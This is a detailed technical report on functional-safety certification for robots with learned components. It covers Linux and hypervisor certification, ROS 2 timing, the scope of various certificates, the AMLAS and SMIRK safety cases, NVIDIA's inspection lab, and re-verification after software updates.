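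NVIDIA's phrase "compatible up to" a level also does not mean certified to it, and on another page NVIDIA describes SC 3 and SIL 2 as targets. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor and its Halos software for certification readiness, according to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026). TÜV SÜD had already inspected the Thor chip and certified Halos Core, but to ISO 26262, the automotive standard. NVIDIA's brief from the same month lists a TÜV Rheinland inspection report as available, so at least part of that inspection seems to have been complete. An inspection report is not an IEC 61508 certificate for the platform, and Halos Core for IGX was available only as early access.

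### Why Linux is hard to certify

Robot makers use Linux because it supports most cameras, networks and GPUs. It is difficult to certify because its developers never wrote down what it must do in a safety function. The source code can't replace these missing requirements because, as Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025) points out, code specifies what a program does, not what it is supposed to do. If Linux sometimes wakes a program 2 ms late, a reviewer may have no requirement to use in deciding whether this is a fault.

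Size makes it harder to write the requirements afterwards. Shape of Code makes a rough estimate based on about 2,000 functions and 10,000 optional behaviours. Testing each for correct and incorrect use would take

(2,000 + 10,000) × 2 = 24,000 test files

before anybody tests combinations of options. A kernel for one robot could leave out much of this, which would reduce the work considerably. But the kernel's developers also release a new version every two or three months, so the project can move on several times before an assessor finishes with one version.

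Long experience with Linux on servers and phones doesn't replace this work. A server may have run for years with different drivers, settings and timing demands, so its operating hours would not reveal a fault in the robot's camera driver that appears only when memory is nearly full.

In 2012 OSADL, an association for open-source software in automation, launched SIL2LinuxMP, the first large attempt to certify Linux for industry. Its initial targets were mobile controllers, robots and injection-moulding machines, and it aimed to reach SIL 2 by mid-2014. FOSDEM's *GNU/Linux for Safety Related Systems* gives April 2015 as the project's start and mid-2017 as its new target. According to OSADL, the project covered only a boot loader, the root file system, the kernel and the C library's connection to the kernel, and left out most of the programs that users run.

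The project set out to qualify a small Linux system to SIL 2 but achieved much less than planned. Its 2018 paper on lessons learned summarised the results and suggested potential solutions to open research questions. In ELISA Project's *Certifying Linux* (2024), one participant still called using Linux in safety-related systems "a challenging activity".

The ELISA Project continues some of this work by developing methods and evidence that companies can use for their own products, but it doesn't certify anything. ELISA Project's *Recap* (2026) describes one group that investigates how Linux could fail. In 2025, the group traced which kernel features real applications use, in order to find the smallest system that would still work. It also studied how Linux separates the memory of different programs and what happens to that separation under stress. For a robot, such tests could show whether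 a crashing mapping program can affect the program that checks distances. Traceability remains unfinished, and the ELISA Project planned sessions for October 2026 on how to link the kernel's requirements, code and tests.

### What the Linux certificates cover

Red Hat has gone furthest with Linux itself. In May 2025, it announced that the assessor exida had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System for cars to ASIL B. ISO 26262's automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A to D, with D the most demanding. Brake lights are an example of ASIL B. According to Shape of Code, Red Hat made up for Linux's missing specification by extracting requirements from its manual pages and writing tests for them. This is a reasonable way to test documented behaviour, but a manual page may omit how long a function can take or what it does when the hardware fails.

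The certificate covers selected parts of the kernel, such as memory management and scheduling, and a restricted set of library functions. Red Hat requires customers to use its signed binaries instead of compiling the source themselves. It lists the Renesas R-Car S4 as the hardware within the safety scope, so a robot computer with an NVIDIA GPU is outside that scope. The kernel is based on version 5.14, from 2021, with many later changes.

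Red Hat's product is a "safety element out of context", meaning that its developers designed it for no particular vehicle and made assumptions about how it would be used. A builder has to check that these assumptions hold. For example, if a supplier assumes that an external watchdog will restart a frozen computer, the builder has to make sure that the system has one. A robot builder would also need an assessor to accept the automotive evidence under IEC 61508.

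*EB corbos Linux for automotive*, from the car software supplier Elektrobit, uses a monitor in a hypervisor outside Linux to intercept and check the kernel's actions, so it does not rely on the kernel to behave correctly. TÜV Nord positively assessed the product's technical feasibility for ASIL B and SIL 2. The TÜV SÜD certificate that Elektrobit (2024) announced covers the base of the hypervisor, to ASIL B, not the complete Linux product.

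Codethink, a British software company, aims for SIL 3 with CTRL OS. In *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment*, Moore (2025) reports for exida that the planned development process for CTRL OS meets the relevant requirements. The assessment excludes hardware and covers four safety features: scheduling critical programs, detecting when they use too much time, detecting missed deadlines, and terminating programs. It does not cover protecting one program's memory from another. Codethink still had to complete the process and submit a final safety case, and in a later announcement it described a successful assessment of CTRL OS as a future step. MENews247's *Codethink Achieves Positive Functional Safety Assessment to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262* reports that exida has also positively assessed Codethink's Trustable Software Framework, which is a development method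 rather than an operating system.

Peter Ladkin, a safety engineer, doubts that a rating like this means anything. In *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* (2025), he argues that only safety functions have a SIL, because only they reduce a specific risk. Software can have a systematic capability, but it gets this from the safety function it supports, and a general-purpose operating system doesn't belong to any particular safety function.

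His objection is convincing against the phrase "SIL 3 Linux", which could make a buyer think anything running on it is safe to SIL 3. It is weaker against the four features in exida's report. IEC 61508 allows a supplier to claim a systematic capability for a part's specified function if customers follow the part's safety manual. "Detect a missed deadline" is specific enough to test, and a robot builder can say exactly how the protective stop depends on it.

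### Separating Linux from a certified system

The alternative is to leave Linux uncertified and run the safety software beside it. On IGX Thor, one of the two Halos Core configurations uses a hypervisor to run Linux and QNX, a real-time operating system, in separate virtual machines. According to QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics*, QNX OS for Safety 8.0 comes with certification evidence up to SIL 3 under IEC 61508 and ASIL D under ISO 26262. QNX has a small kernel and runs most drivers as separate programs, so less code can crash the whole system.

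Suppose the learned policy runs under Linux while a QNX program reads a certified scanner and limits the robot's speed. If Linux crashes, the QNX program can still stop the robot. Robot makers can update their Linux applications without changing the QNX program, although they have to check that the two don't affect each other.

This makes the hypervisor part of the safety argument. If a fault in it lets Linux overwrite QNX's memory, the certificate for QNX doesn't help. The hypervisor needs the systematic capability that the safety function requires. Work to bring Xen, an open-source alternative to commercial hypervisors, to this level is still under way. According to the ELISA Project, a speaker from the chip maker AMD described the "final phase" of this work, on test coverage and remaining gaps, at a conference in May 2026.

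Virtual machines also share physical hardware. If Linux uses most of the memory bandwidth, the QNX program may run late even though Linux can't change the program's data. The builder can limit Linux's share, if the hardware allows it, and measure the QNX program's response time under the heaviest load. A failed power supply or an overheated chip stops both systems, so something outside the chip has to bring the robot to a safe state.

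On IGX Thor, a QNX program on the main processors can support a function only up to SIL 2, because the chip is rated SIL 2 for random failures and a better operating system doesn't raise that rating. For SIL 3, the builder would have to use the safety island or a second channel.

### ROS 2 and messages that arrive late

Despite its name, Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) runs on top of an operating system such as Linux. In ROS 2, a robot's software consists of nodes, programs that each do one job. A camera node might publish images, a detector node might use them to locate people, and a third node might plan the robot's path. An implementation of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard usually carries the messages between nodes.

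Messages can wait in a queue if the receiving node is busy. With 20 messages per second and a queue of ten, the oldest message may be half a second old when the node reads it, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s will have travelled 0.75 m in that time. A queue of one avoids this delay for distance readings, where only the latest value matters. It would be dangerous for events such as "a person has entered", because the next message could overwrite the warning.

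The executor decides which of a node's waiting tasks runs next. A standard single-threaded executor finishes each task before starting another. If updating the map takes 200 ms, a stop message that arrives just after the update begins has to wait, and the robot travels another 0.3 m. Developers can put urgent tasks in a separate thread with a higher priority, but then they have to show that the threads don't block each other, as can happen when both need the same data.

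Many ROS 2 programs also request memory while running. A request can take longer when memory is fragmented and can fail when memory is full. The usual remedy is to reserve all memory at start-up, which means setting a maximum size for every message and list. A node that reports detected people would need a fixed limit, say 50, and a defined response to the fifty-first person, such as stopping the robot.

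Measured delays in ROS 2 depend on the set-up. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes a study by Kronauer and colleagues in which messages passed through a chain of nodes faster when the nodes sent messages more often, especially in long chains. Another study in the survey found longer delays when the executor gave incoming messages priority over timers. Hyperthreading, in which two threads share a processor core, and variable clock speeds also slowed the whole chain. Changing the DDS implementation had little effect on communication time itself.

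These results help developers tune a robot, but they don't give the worst-case delay. Kronauer and colleagues measured the 95th percentile, the delay that 5% of messages exceed. At 20 messages per second, an average of one message per second exceeds it. A protective distance has to cover the slowest message, or the robot has to stop when a message's delay exceeds the limit.

A safety protocol such as PROFIsafe, which the Siemens humanoid cell used over Wi-Fi, can enforce such a limit without a certified ROS 2. ROS 2 can then lose or delay messages without preventing a stop. NVIDIA offers Edge Safety Link as a basis for such protocols between IGX and safety sensors or actuators. These protocols protect messages only in transit. If a ROS 2 node calculates the wrong distance, the receiver will accept it as valid.

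Some developers have instead changed ROS 2 itself. Apex.AI sells a derivative for vehicles, developed for certification to ISO 26262, and Space ROS adapts the open version to spacecraft software rules. A certificate for a derivative would cover a particular version of the message-passing software, not the thousands of freely available ROS 2 packages for navigation, grasping and cameras. A builder who uses one of these packages in a safety function has to assess it separately.

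A platform can be well supported without being certified for safety. In *Bringing enterprise Linux to the robotics frontier*, Osier-Mixon (2026) announced in September that ROS 2 now supports Red Hat Enterprise Linux at tier 1, its highest support level. But the ASIL B certificate belongs to a different Red Hat product, the In-Vehicle Operating System. NVIDIA says its own robotics middleware is available, but "not yet for safety applications".

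### A plausible robot computer

A builder of a mobile manipulator for a warehouse could use a certified laser scanner to detect obstacles, IGX Thor to run the robot's software, and a separate certified safety controller that can cut power to the motors.

| Part | Task | Possible role in a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner and safety controller | Stop the robot when something is too close | Yes, up to the levels on their certificates, typically PL d for the scanner |
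| Safety island | Compare measured speed with the permitted speed | Up to SIL 3, if the program and the speed sensors also qualify |
| QNX on the main processors | Select the protective field for each workstation | Up to SIL 2, if the hypervisor and the program also qualify |
| GPU with a person detector | Slow the robot early | SIL 2 at most for the hardware; no level for detection without evidence of the miss rate |
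| Linux, ROS 2 and the learned policy | Plan routes and pick up goods | None |

The levels for IGX Thor are upper limits based on NVIDIA's ratings, and an assessor still has to accept them for the finished robot. The protective stop avoids this uncertainty because it doesn't pass through IGX Thor. If the scanner, the controller and the power switches have dangerous failure rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸, 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d. Routing the stop through the main chip would add that chip's rate. If that rate were 4 × 10⁻⁷, the total would rise to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷. The function could still reach PL d, but the chip would account for about four-fifths of the total.

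Where to run protective field selection is harder to decide. A wrong selection could leave the scanner monitoring too small an area, so this task needs the same safety level as the stop. The builder could run it on QNX or have the safety controller select the field based on certified position switches. The switches are less flexible, but they don't require any argument about hypervisors or shared memory.

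Before the robot goes into service, the builder should crash Linux, fill its memory, overload the GPU and flood ROS 2 with messages, and measure how long the protective stop takes each time. If the stop takes longer in any of these tests than in normal operation, it depends on a part that the safety calculation left out.

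## What do existing safety cases and certificates cover?

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for a robot or machine safety function that states how reliably a learned model recognises people. The closest is probably the SIL 1 certification that a Czech company has announced for its neural-network camera sensor, though it has not announced the exact scope. Other ratings that suppliers mention alongside AI apply to a development process, a chip or a communication link.

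### What the assessor examined

Before relying on a certificate, a robot builder has to find out what the assessor examined:

| Object | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Development process | The company has suitable procedures | Whether a particular product followed them |
| Concept | The planned design could meet the standard | Whether the finished product does |
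| Chip or operating system | The part can serve in safety functions up to a stated level | Whatever runs on it |
| Device, such as a sensor | The device performs its stated function, with a known failure rate | The controller, the brakes and the sensor's position |
| Complete safety function | The machine stops as specified | Hazards that this function does not address |
| Finished robot | The robot meets the standard in its stated uses | The site where it will work |

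Process certificates can be mistaken for product certificates. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Functional Safety Management System*, issued by the assessor exida, is marked "SIL 3 Capable" but covers the sensor maker's development process in Mannheim. Exida writes in the restrictions that the certificate does not address whether any product complies with IEC 61508. TÜV SÜD (2026) likewise certified the management system that Pilz uses to develop and produce safety components up to SIL 3. Pilz has a separate certificate for its PNOZmulti 2 controller, and TÜV SÜD makes the assessment report and the user documentation mandatory parts of that certificate.

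A product certificate covers a stated version of an existing product, while a concept approval covers a plan, such as the trailer-loading design that TÜV Rheinland inspected for NVIDIA. An inspection report records what an inspector checked and found, and a certifier may later use it as evidence.

Companies and journalists do not always distinguish between these terms. In its June announcement, NVIDIA (2026) mentioned TÜV SÜD's "inspection" of the base software Halos Core for ISO 26262, while Robotics 24/7 reported a "certification". NVIDIA itself describes Halos Core as certified to automotive safety standards in a technical article, so a buyer should ask to see the document.

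### A certified 3D sensor

Sonair, a Norwegian company, makes an ultrasonic sensor called ADAR that monitors the space around a robot. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers hardware version 1.3.5 with software version 2.0.0. The certified function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects in a protective zone and bring the machine to a safe state. The objects must be larger than the sensor's stated detection capability.

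exida rates the sensor PL d and "SIL 2 Capable". Of 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours, self-tests detect 2,801. The other 150 give a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 15% of the upper limit for PL d. "Capable" means that a builder can use the sensor in a function up to SIL 2, but has to verify the level of the complete function separately. With the controller and contactors from Siemens's emergency-stop example, the total would be

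1.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.56 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is still within PL d.

The certificate does not mention machine learning. In principle, the certified function does not need it, because the sensor only has to detect that something is in the zone, not identify it as a person or a pallet. Sonair may still use a learned model to process the echoes, so a buyer who needs to know should ask for the assessment report.

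The same distinction applies to certified 3D cameras. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes SICK's safeVisionary2, a PL c-certified camera that measures distances by timing reflected light. Its protective field can stop a robot without recognising anyone, so its certification is not evidence that a learned person detector could reach PL c.

A certificate can also give separate failure rates for different functions. For a PL d sensor and controller system sold by Leuze, the rates without the optional PROFIsafe connection include 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the overall safety functions and 5.13 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for muting.

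### Cameras that contain a neural network

Invanta's NeuraSafe camera is meant to recognise people near presses, crushers and robots, and to stop the machine. The company's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces SIL 1 certification under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508.

Invanta's device is a small box with a camera and a computing unit. A neural network on that unit analyses the machine's surroundings in real time, according to Brno Region, a website about the area's companies. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník attributes the certificate to "TÜV", a name that several separate companies share.

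The certificate might cover the recognition of people under stated conditions, or only the hardware and software that run the network. The difference matters even at SIL 1, where the limit would allow at most one missed person per million entries if there are ten entries an hour. Showing this by tests alone would take about three million independent entries without a miss. Invanta gives no miss rate in its announcement.

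LUIS Technology's *World innovation* presents another camera, which uses AI to detect people around commercial vehicles and mobile machinery. The only item the supplier lists with a safety level is "Safe Communication (ASIL-B)", which covers the transmission of the camera's messages, not whether the network has recognised a person.

Assessors now have a common basis for testing how systems recognise people, at least in Germany. The DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, has a test principle for visual systems that distinguish people from objects by their shape (DGUV, 2026). It has applied since 1 February 2026 and refers to the ISO standard for the pedestrian dummies that carmakers use. Passing a test with dummies would not establish a failure rate for real workers.

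### How to build a safety case for a learned component

An assessor certifying the network itself would need an argument about its data and training as well as its hardware. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) sets out how to build one. This method, from the University of York, has become a common starting point for safety cases in this field.

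The developer starts with a claim, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements in this operating domain", and divides it into smaller claims until a document or test result can support each one. AMLAS provides a template for every stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies them to a pedestrian-braking system and publishes the complete argument, code and data:

| AMLAS stage | What the developer has to justify | Evidence for SMIRK |
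|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which safety requirements fall to the learned component | A hazard workshop, which identified missed pedestrians and needless braking |
| Requirements | How to make them measurable | Limits on misses, false detections and position errors |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Checks of distances, positions, ages and sexes |
| Model | The choice of network and its training | Internal tests on 139,526 images |
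| Verification | That the model also works on data kept out of training | Separate tests on 208,884 images |
| Deployment | That it works inside the complete system | Simulated driving tests |

If verification reveals a weakness, the developer returns to an earlier stage and may have to change the data or even the requirements. As with PAS 8800, the developer can trace requirements to data and test results.

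AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the requirements for the complete system as given. If those requirements allow too high a miss rate, a developer can complete every AMLAS stage and still build an unsafe robot. Hawkins and colleagues therefore expect a separate safety case for the whole system. Their guidance also focuses on supervised learning before deployment, so it does not fully cover a policy that learns by trial and error.

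### What the SMIRK case shows

SMIRK exists only in a simulator. Its operating domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision with the car, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data. The car brakes only if the first network finds a pedestrian and the second accepts the image.

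The team generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians, using eight computer-generated figures, and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones. It kept the figures for training, internal testing and verification separate. The verification results, as shares of the images at the stated distance, were:

| Measure | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
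| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The pedestrian network alone had too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved this but raised the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved one figure, a male construction worker. The three training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected him because of his work clothes.

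When SMIRK rejects an image as unfamiliar, it leaves braking to the driver. A robot without a driver would have to stop instead. Otherwise, its safety monitor could reject an image of a person in work clothes, and the robot would keep driving towards them.

The case also applies one limit inconsistently. The requirements allow the system to miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results section accepts up to 3%. With the anomaly detector, the figure was 2.3%, which meets the second limit but not the first. An outside assessor could find this discrepancy because the team published both the requirements and the results.

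In the driving tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hardly slowed from 16 m/s.

The team acknowledges several gaps. The simulated scenes contain little besides the road and the pedestrian, so the network has few objects to mistake for a person. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. Partly hidden people are harder to detect, and the anomaly detector is too unreliable to use within 10 m. The team adapted its performance limits from earlier work rather than deriving them from a tolerable accident rate. The 7% limit therefore cannot support a SIL or PL, even though SMIRK meets it.

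Because of liability concerns, the industrial partners were so reluctant to be associated with a safety claim that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The team also warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. A certificate, by contrast, would require a named manufacturer and assessor to take responsibility for it.

### What followed, and what exists for robots

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to learning by trial and error. Developers' choice of reward influences which situations a policy explores, and therefore which data it learns from, so the data and model stages overlap. The paper's example is a delivery vehicle. A trial with a physical robot, including the step from simulation to the real world, was still future work.

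The closest published counterpart to SMIRK for robots is the work by Kurzidem and colleagues on a person detector for a fixed arm, but it does not evaluate the remedies, so it is not a complete safety case. In a white paper on the same work, Fraunhofer IKS states that technical and legal challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* also describes its camera-based person detection for human-robot work as a prototype.

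### NVIDIA's inspection lab and Agility's Digit

Agility is preparing its humanoid Digit for certification with help from NVIDIA. Agility is building NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos Core software into Digit's system for detecting people. Under the plan NVIDIA announced in June 2026, its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab will inspect Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity, and an outside certifier will then assess the finished system.

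The lab mainly checks whether a customer has integrated NVIDIA's platform correctly. It issues an inspection certificate and a report, which the customer takes to a certifier such as TÜV Rheinland, exida or UL Solutions. According to NVIDIA, customers do not have to evaluate the platform again and can concentrate on their own application. For Digit, however, the application includes recognising people, which is the hardest part. The certifier would still need evidence of how often Digit misses them, how long it takes to stop and whether it can do so without falling.

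NVIDIA has a conflict of interest because it sells the platform, inspects products built on it, and leads the working groups for IEC 61508 and TS 22440. An inspector who found a serious fault in the platform could delay customers' products and hurt NVIDIA's sales. A serious fault that the lab overlooked could affect every robot that uses the platform. NVIDIA also has an interest in standards whose requirements its products already meet.

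The first of two safeguards NVIDIA can point to is its lab's accreditation by ANAB, an American accreditation board, under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. Laurie Locascio, who heads ANAB's parent organisation ANSI, said in NVIDIA's announcement that the accreditation confirms the lab's "competence and impartiality". But accreditation covers the lab's organisation and methods, not whether a particular robot is safe. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 also allows an inspection body to be part of a company that supplies the products it inspects, if the company keeps inspection and supply separate. NVIDIA did not say in its announcement which type of independence the lab has.

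Outside certifiers are the stronger safeguard, because they make the final decision and can reject the lab's findings. The protection they provide depends on what they check themselves. NVIDIA says six of them recognise the lab as part of their certification process, which could mean anything from reading its report to accepting its results without repeating any tests. NVIDIA also cannot set the requirements alone, because national committees vote on IEC standards.

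Certifiers can have business ties to NVIDIA as well. 财联社's *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture are using NVIDIA technology to speed up independent certification, which could bring factories into production up to 30% sooner. This is a reason for certifiers to disclose which of the lab's results they have checked, though it is not evidence of biased assessments. For Digit, the certifier could repeat a sample of the lab's tests and make its own choice of people, clothes and postures for the detection tests.

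## What must be checked again after a fleet software update?

A certificate applies to a stated version of a product, so even a small update needs new evidence. The amount of evidence depends on what the update can affect. Retraining the person detector can make nearly all of the person-detection tests out of date, but a robot maker can replace an entire grasping policy without repeating them.

### The modification procedure in IEC 61508

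IEC 61508-3 has a clause on changing software already in service. CASS (2023), a British scheme for assessing functional safety, lists the evidence an assessor should look for. Work starts only after an authorised person approves a change request that gives the proposed change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect. The team then analyses the impact, returns to the affected phase of the life cycle, makes the change and repeats the later steps that depend on it. It retests the changed modules and any others the change affects, and revalidates the system to the extent the SIL requires. The plan has to cover every installed copy, including those at other sites.

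Suppose a controller does not respond to a light curtain in set-up mode. If the programmer reversed a condition, the team goes back to coding. If the specification omits set-up mode, the team has to correct the specification first, and then the design, code and tests.

An impact analysis determines how a change to one component affects other components and systems. exida's *So What's an Impact Analysis?* suggests asking which versions and modules the change affects, whether any of them are safety-critical, and which tests need to change. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues point out in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that IEC 61508 requires the analysis but does not explain how to do it. They consider traceability essential and report that inadequate analyses have delayed products by months or years.

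### When retraining changes every parameter

In conventional software, an engineer can trace function calls and shared data from a changed line to list the modules that depend on it. But retraining a person detector can slightly change all ten million of its parameters. An engineer comparing the old and new files would then see ten million differences, but couldn't tell from them whether the detector still finds kneeling workers.

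The engineer can still see which programs use the detector's output, but has to repeat all the tests of the detector itself. If the new version uses additional images, the engineer has to start again from the data requirements.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 treats impact analysis as applying to AI and recommends planning for changes during development. A model change protocol would define what the team does when an anomaly or a new requirement requires a change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that developers should record which versions each check covered and mark dependent checks as out of date when a version changes. This record can become large. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the safety argument for one self-driving vehicle may have over 150 parts.

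Retraining can also be frequent. *AWML* (2025), a paper on an open-source framework for driving perception, describes releasing a new base model every few months. Developers then fine-tune each product's model from the new base, not from that product's previous model. A weakness they had corrected for one product could therefore return, so they have to test for it again.

### Three updates to one fleet

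Suppose a company operates 200 mobile manipulators. A certified scanner and safety controller stop each robot when something is too close. A learned detector also stops it for people on ladders, and an assessor has accepted this detector as part of the safety function. A learned grasping policy runs outside the safety function. The company is considering three separate updates:

| Update | What can remain valid | What to check again |
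|---|---|---|
| New grasping policy | The safety controller's code and certificate | Loads, speeds and reach; stopping distance; stops per day; new hazards, such as sharp objects; load on shared computers |
| Retrained person detector | Hardware failure rates and runtime code | Training data; miss rate in each condition; people the old version detected; thresholds and monitors; response time; the complete stop |
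| Same weights, new compiler | Training data and labels; earlier detection results, if the outputs are equivalent | Differences in output; detections near the threshold; longest response time; memory use; handling of errors |

An update to the grasping policy can change the robot's stopping distance even if no safety code changes. Suppose a robot carrying one 10 kg crate has a total mass of 100 kg, and its brakes exert 150 N, giving a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². If the new policy carries three crates at once, the total rises to 120 kg and the deceleration falls to 1.25 m/s². From 1.5 m/s, the robot now stops in 1.2 s and 0.90 m instead of 1.0 s and 0.75 m. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.32 m in the extra 0.2 s, so the protective distance has to grow by 0.47 m.

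The builder can avoid this recalculation by designing the stop for the heaviest load from the start and having the safety controller enforce that limit. The number of stops per day still matters because it determines how soon the contactors wear out.

The company has to retrain the person detector offline and release a frozen version, because TR 5469's table rules out learning in operation at this usage level. The new version needs its own evidence on how often it misses people, from samples as large as before. If the detector's monitor compares the network's inner-layer outputs with recordings from the old version, the company also has to make new recordings and set a new alarm threshold.

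Repeated retraining can also weaken a test. Suppose a detector that misses too many people has a 5% chance of passing. If the company trains five such versions and tests each one, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The final test therefore needs pictures that the team has not used to choose between versions.

A new compiler may change the order of additions, and therefore the rounding, even though the weights stay the same. The company can run the old and new builds on the same 100,000 varied images and compare the scores. If the largest difference is 0.002 and the detection threshold is 0.5, only scores between 0.498 and 0.502 could have crossed the threshold in this test, and an engineer can inspect those cases. Images outside the test might produce larger differences. If the network uses only integers, the company may be able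 to require identical outputs.

Timing needs a separate comparison under full load. The new build might reduce the average response from 40 to 30 ms but raise the longest from 60 to 110 ms. A robot that stops when a response takes longer than 100 ms would then sometimes stop unnecessarily, and one without a deadline could react too late. The compiler also needs assessment, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508-3 has an annex on confidence in such tools.

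In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because of a runtime problem that looked like a perception error. Tesla told the US road safety regulator that, after an update, a communication fault between two chips made the video networks run less consistently. Some cars then calculated false speeds for other vehicles and could brake without reason. Tesla withdrew the update and released a corrected version within days. Testing the networks only on stored images would probably have missed this fault.

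### Better on average, worse on some cases

An updated model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old model handled correctly. Researchers call these cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test samples that the old model classifies correctly and the new model gets wrong.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, replaced an image classifier with a larger one that also learned 500 additional categories. On the original 500 categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. But 6.14% of the images were classified correctly before the update and incorrectly after it, which means 9.37% changed from incorrect to correct.

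Ricci and colleagues' training method favours the original categories and teaches the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. It reduced negative flips to 3.79% and the error rate on the original categories to 19.23%. They trained every model from scratch, which they describe as the hardest case, so a lightly fine-tuned detector may have fewer negative flips. Even so, a rate of 3.79% would be far too high for a person detector.

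Robot skills can change even more. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, simulated a two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole, with separate learned modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Replacing only the reaching module with another trained version changed the success rate of the whole task by anywhere from −59 to +55 percentage points. They started the old and new combinations from the same positions, so starting conditions could not explain the result.

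The same paired method works for a detector. Suppose the old version missed 100 of 10,000 people and the new one misses 80. The new version may detect 20 of the people the old one missed and still detect everyone else, or it may detect 90 of them and miss 70 people the old one detected. In the second case, the company should examine those 70 misses before releasing the update. It should also doubt the improvement, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least as uneven as 90 to 70 more than one time in ten.

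Qin and colleagues also tried a method that first tests the new module alone and runs the whole task only when the result is close. Over 48 simulated updates, it took half the effort of testing the whole task for every update. It agreed with the reference decision 81.25% of the time, which leaves 9 wrong decisions. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding which grasping policy to try, but not for releasing a person detector.

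Developers can try to protect an important group of cases during training. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe a Fujitsu project that updated a network for car images and suppressed losses in one chosen class by changing the training objective. A robot maker might use a similar method to protect the detection of kneeling workers. However, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that checks on earlier skills protect only the skills they test. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), an update can also make a model more easily misled by altered images while its answers on the original images stay correct. The company should therefore also repeat its tests with altered images.

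### How much of the old record still counts?

IEC 61508 accepts operating experience only from an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. By that rule, a million hours without a dangerous failure on the old detector would not count towards certifying the updated one. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* is slightly less strict, because it allows analysis and testing to make up for differences in the conditions of use. Salako and colleagues argue that experience with a slightly different version is still relevant, but that it is hard to say how relevant.

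Believing that the new version is better is not enough. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system with a known failure probability p per demand. If an assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse, its expected failure probability could be as high as

1 − (1 − p)c

If the old version misses one in 10 million entries and there is 99% confidence that the new version is no worse, the worst-case probability that the new version misses an entry is about one in 100. Almost all of that comes from the remaining 1% of doubt, because a worse version could fail every time. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's reliability distribution as the starting point for the new one, because the result is too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be better.

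Tests of the new version reduce this doubt. Suppose the limit is again 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and the assessor is 90% confident that each version meets a goal of 10⁻⁸ and 95% confident that the new one is no worse. The formula from Salako and colleagues then gives these requirements for 95% confidence in the limit:

| Failure-free hours with the old version | Failure-free hours needed with the new version |
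|---|---|
| Record not used | 755,000 |
| 755,000 | 509,000 |
| 4.6 million | 169,000 |

Two hundred robots running around the clock accumulate 169,000 hours in 35 days and 509,000 in 106 days. A company that updates its detector every three months would therefore have to complete a very long record with the old version before the next release, which would need its own argument.

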